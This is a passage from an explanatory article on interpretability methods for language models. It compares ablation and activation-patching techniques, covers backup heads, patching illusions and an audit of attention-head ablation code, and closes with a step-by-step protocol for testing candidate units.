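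One neuron from the group for naming a capital also had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. Changing its activity alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found even greater concentration when they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They replaced a neuron's activity with its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. In each model, doing this to one or two neurons removed between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers had first noticed these neurons because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply, so in this case a correlation led directly to units with a large influence.

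### Zero, mean and swapped-input ablation

These studies replaced a unit's activity in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists zero, mean and swapped-input ablation as the most widely used methods.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares ablation methods by splitting a component's activity into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Swapping in the component's activity from another input keeps the average but replaces the varying part.

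Ahmad and colleagues put all three on a single scale, which they call the dose. Let a(x) be a neuron's activity on a statement, a(x′) its activity on the matching statement of the opposite kind, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to the value v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

The normal value has a dose of +1 and the swapped value a dose of −1. At a dose of 0, the neuron's activity is the same for both statements. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5.2 for a true statement and 4.8 for the matching false one, with an overall mean of 5. Suppose also that its activity adds directly to the logit for "true".

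| Replacement | New activity on the true statement | Change in the logit | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean | 5.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Swapped input | 4.8 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 | −25 |

Zeroing this neuron changes the logit 13 times as much as swapping does, and almost all of that change is unrelated to the difference between true and false. On the false statement, zeroing has a dose of +25, so it could make the model more confident in the right answer.

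The dose of mean ablation also varies between statements. If another pair of statements gives activities of 5.4 and 5.2, setting the neuron to 5.0 on the true statement is a dose of −3, which goes beyond a full swap. Swapping keeps the neuron within its normal range but tests only what differs between the two inputs, so swapping activity between two prompts about apples reveals little about how the model recognises apples.

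The choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters in some models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to silence units associated with grammatical rules and compared the resulting losses in accuracy. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose units had average activations near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are far from zero.

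*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar results when it removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. (A head is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer.) Performance on school maths problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, compared with 6% for five random heads.

### Compensation by later components

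Ablating a component can make it look unimportant even when the replacement value is well chosen, because later components can compensate for its removal. In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help it produce "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up for much of the loss, as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

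Backups can be impossible to identify in an intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect. Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

score = effect of removing the candidate after the main heads are gone − its effect while they are present

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

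The researchers tested whether the backups' response mattered by removing the main heads and holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs. Holding those eight heads reduced the gap between the names by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead.

A correlational score based on which heads were active together ranked the known backups almost as well, at 93%. But its eight highest-ranked heads were worse substitutes for the real backups than random heads were. Removing them along with the main heads left a gap between the names that differed by 1.79 from the gap left by removing the real backups. The difference was 0.99 for the conditional method and 1.24 for random heads. Only eight of the 141 candidates were known backups, so a good overall ranking could still put several wrong heads at the top.

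The word "backup" suggests that these components switch on when something breaks. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In their true-or-false task, many later neurons push against the main neuron's signal even in the undamaged model. The contribution of a later neuron to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here λ is the dose given to the main neuron, "own" is what the later neuron contributes when that dose is zero, and γ measures how it responds to the main neuron's signal. If own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the later neuron contributes −2 in normal operation, −0.5 when the main neuron carries no signal, and +1 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only normal operation with the reversed signal would see a harmful neuron become helpful, even though own and γ are the same in both cases.

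Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The proportion with a negative γ may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. They also studied only one task in detail, but the same rule described seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task, all with a negative γ.

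If the rest of the network compensates for a removed unit and the output changes little, the ablation still correctly shows that the unit's causal influence on that output is small. But it doesn't measure how much the unit normally contributes. An experimenter can estimate that by removing the unit while holding the later components at their normal values.

### When patching and ablation disagree

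*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree even if no component compensates. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two units' activities is positive and "no" when it is negative. On one input both units are at −0.5, so the answer is "no". On another both are at +1, so the answer is "yes".

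| Change to the first input's run | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch one unit with its value from the second input | +0.5 | Yes |
| Set one unit to zero | −0.5 | No |

The results suggest that each unit can determine the answer when patched, yet neither is needed when ablated. Both findings are correct because patching a unit changes the output by the difference between the unit's values on the two inputs, while ablating it by zeroing changes the output by its value on one input.

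Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small trained transformer. Patching one component flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the matching signal from the component's weights still left 57% of answers correct. The "an" neuron's 50% recovery has the same limitation. It shows the neuron's effect when set to its apple value, but GPT-2 might still write "an" without that neuron.

### Patching along a direction the model does not use

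Patching can also produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch a direction that combines several units instead of patching whole units.

Suppose unit 1's activity is −1 for one input and +1 for another, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The output equals unit 2's activity, which is zero for both inputs. Now suppose a researcher patches the direction in which both units rise equally, replacing the first input's value along that direction with the second's.

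| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| First input after the patch | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The inputs produce different activations in unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, and the patch moves part of that difference into unit 2, which does. The result looks like proof that the network uses this direction to tell the inputs apart. Patching the units separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would change the output.

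Khemais notes that earlier research found such illusions in language models and that they can pass the usual tests of whether a signal is sufficient and necessary. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this interpretation. The example at least shows the illusion is possible. Removing a direction carries the same risk. Removing the combined direction on the first input would raise unit 2 to 0.5 and change the output. Comparing the result with that of removing a random direction, as Oskin did, wouldn't rule this out.

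### An audit of attention-head ablation

Simpler mistakes can be just as serious. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited experiments that removed attention heads from GPT-2 small, which has 144. The original code set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's.

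Huang corrected the code so that it silenced each head before the mixing. The correlation between the original and corrected results was only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

The audit used a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time. An ablation can do damage here without changing accuracy, because a correct word whose probability falls from 90% to 55% is still the model's top choice. On a comparison task, simple addition, the model got every sum wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which can change in both situations.

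Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Silencing one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for sets of five random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

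The chosen heads clearly affected copying, but it was less clear that their effect was specific to copying. They affected copying by 0.139 nats more than addition. About 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, and this rose to 27% in a larger test with 500 examples. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did have a clearly larger effect on copying.

Huang used only zero ablation and notes that it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. This is a particular concern in GPT-2, the model for which zero and mean ablation of grammar units agreed least.

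Random controls can also change the interpretation of a result. In the grammar study, setting the selected units to a typical activity level lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the apparent effect could have come from disturbing that many units, regardless of which ones they were.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports an even clearer failure in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention patterns matched known regulatory links between genes, then removed heads and measured how well the model predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 50 heads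 changed the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Removing the top-ranked heads did affect the model, since it changed the raw outputs much more than removing random heads did.

### Testing candidates from a map

A practical test can use a correlational map to choose candidates and interventions to find out what they do.

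1. Split the data. Use one part to make the map and choose the candidates. Before testing them, choose the output to measure, and make sure the measure can register both small and large changes.
2. Silence each candidate alone. Check that the code changes only the intended unit, and compare at least two replacement values, such as the mean and the value on a matched input.
3. Silence the candidates in groups. A group effect larger than the sum of the single effects suggests redundancy. Then test units outside the group while the group is silent, since some may be backups.
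4. Restore the signal. With the whole group silenced, return one unit at a time to its normal activity and see how much of the behaviour comes back.
5. Repeat the tests on random units from the same layers with similar levels of activity, and on an unrelated task. The first comparison shows whether the candidates matter more than other units, and the second whether their effect is specific to the behaviour.
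6. Repeat the main tests on the held-out data, including inputs that differ from those used to make the map.

Restoring signals helps separate redundant causes from bystanders. In the first worked example, silencing A, B1 and B2 together stops C from firing. Restoring B1 alone brings C's rate back to 0.10, while restoring A alone leaves it at zero. Restoring one unit at a time can still miss units that work only in combination, so restoring pairs is also worthwhile.

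Testing every group of units is rarely practical, so one shortcut is to halve a large group repeatedly. This can quickly locate a single important unit, but it can fail with redundant ones, because silencing either half alone may have no effect. Computing time is not much of an obstacle for small models. Huang's main set of tests on all 144 heads, including the random controls, took less than four minutes on a laptop-class processor.
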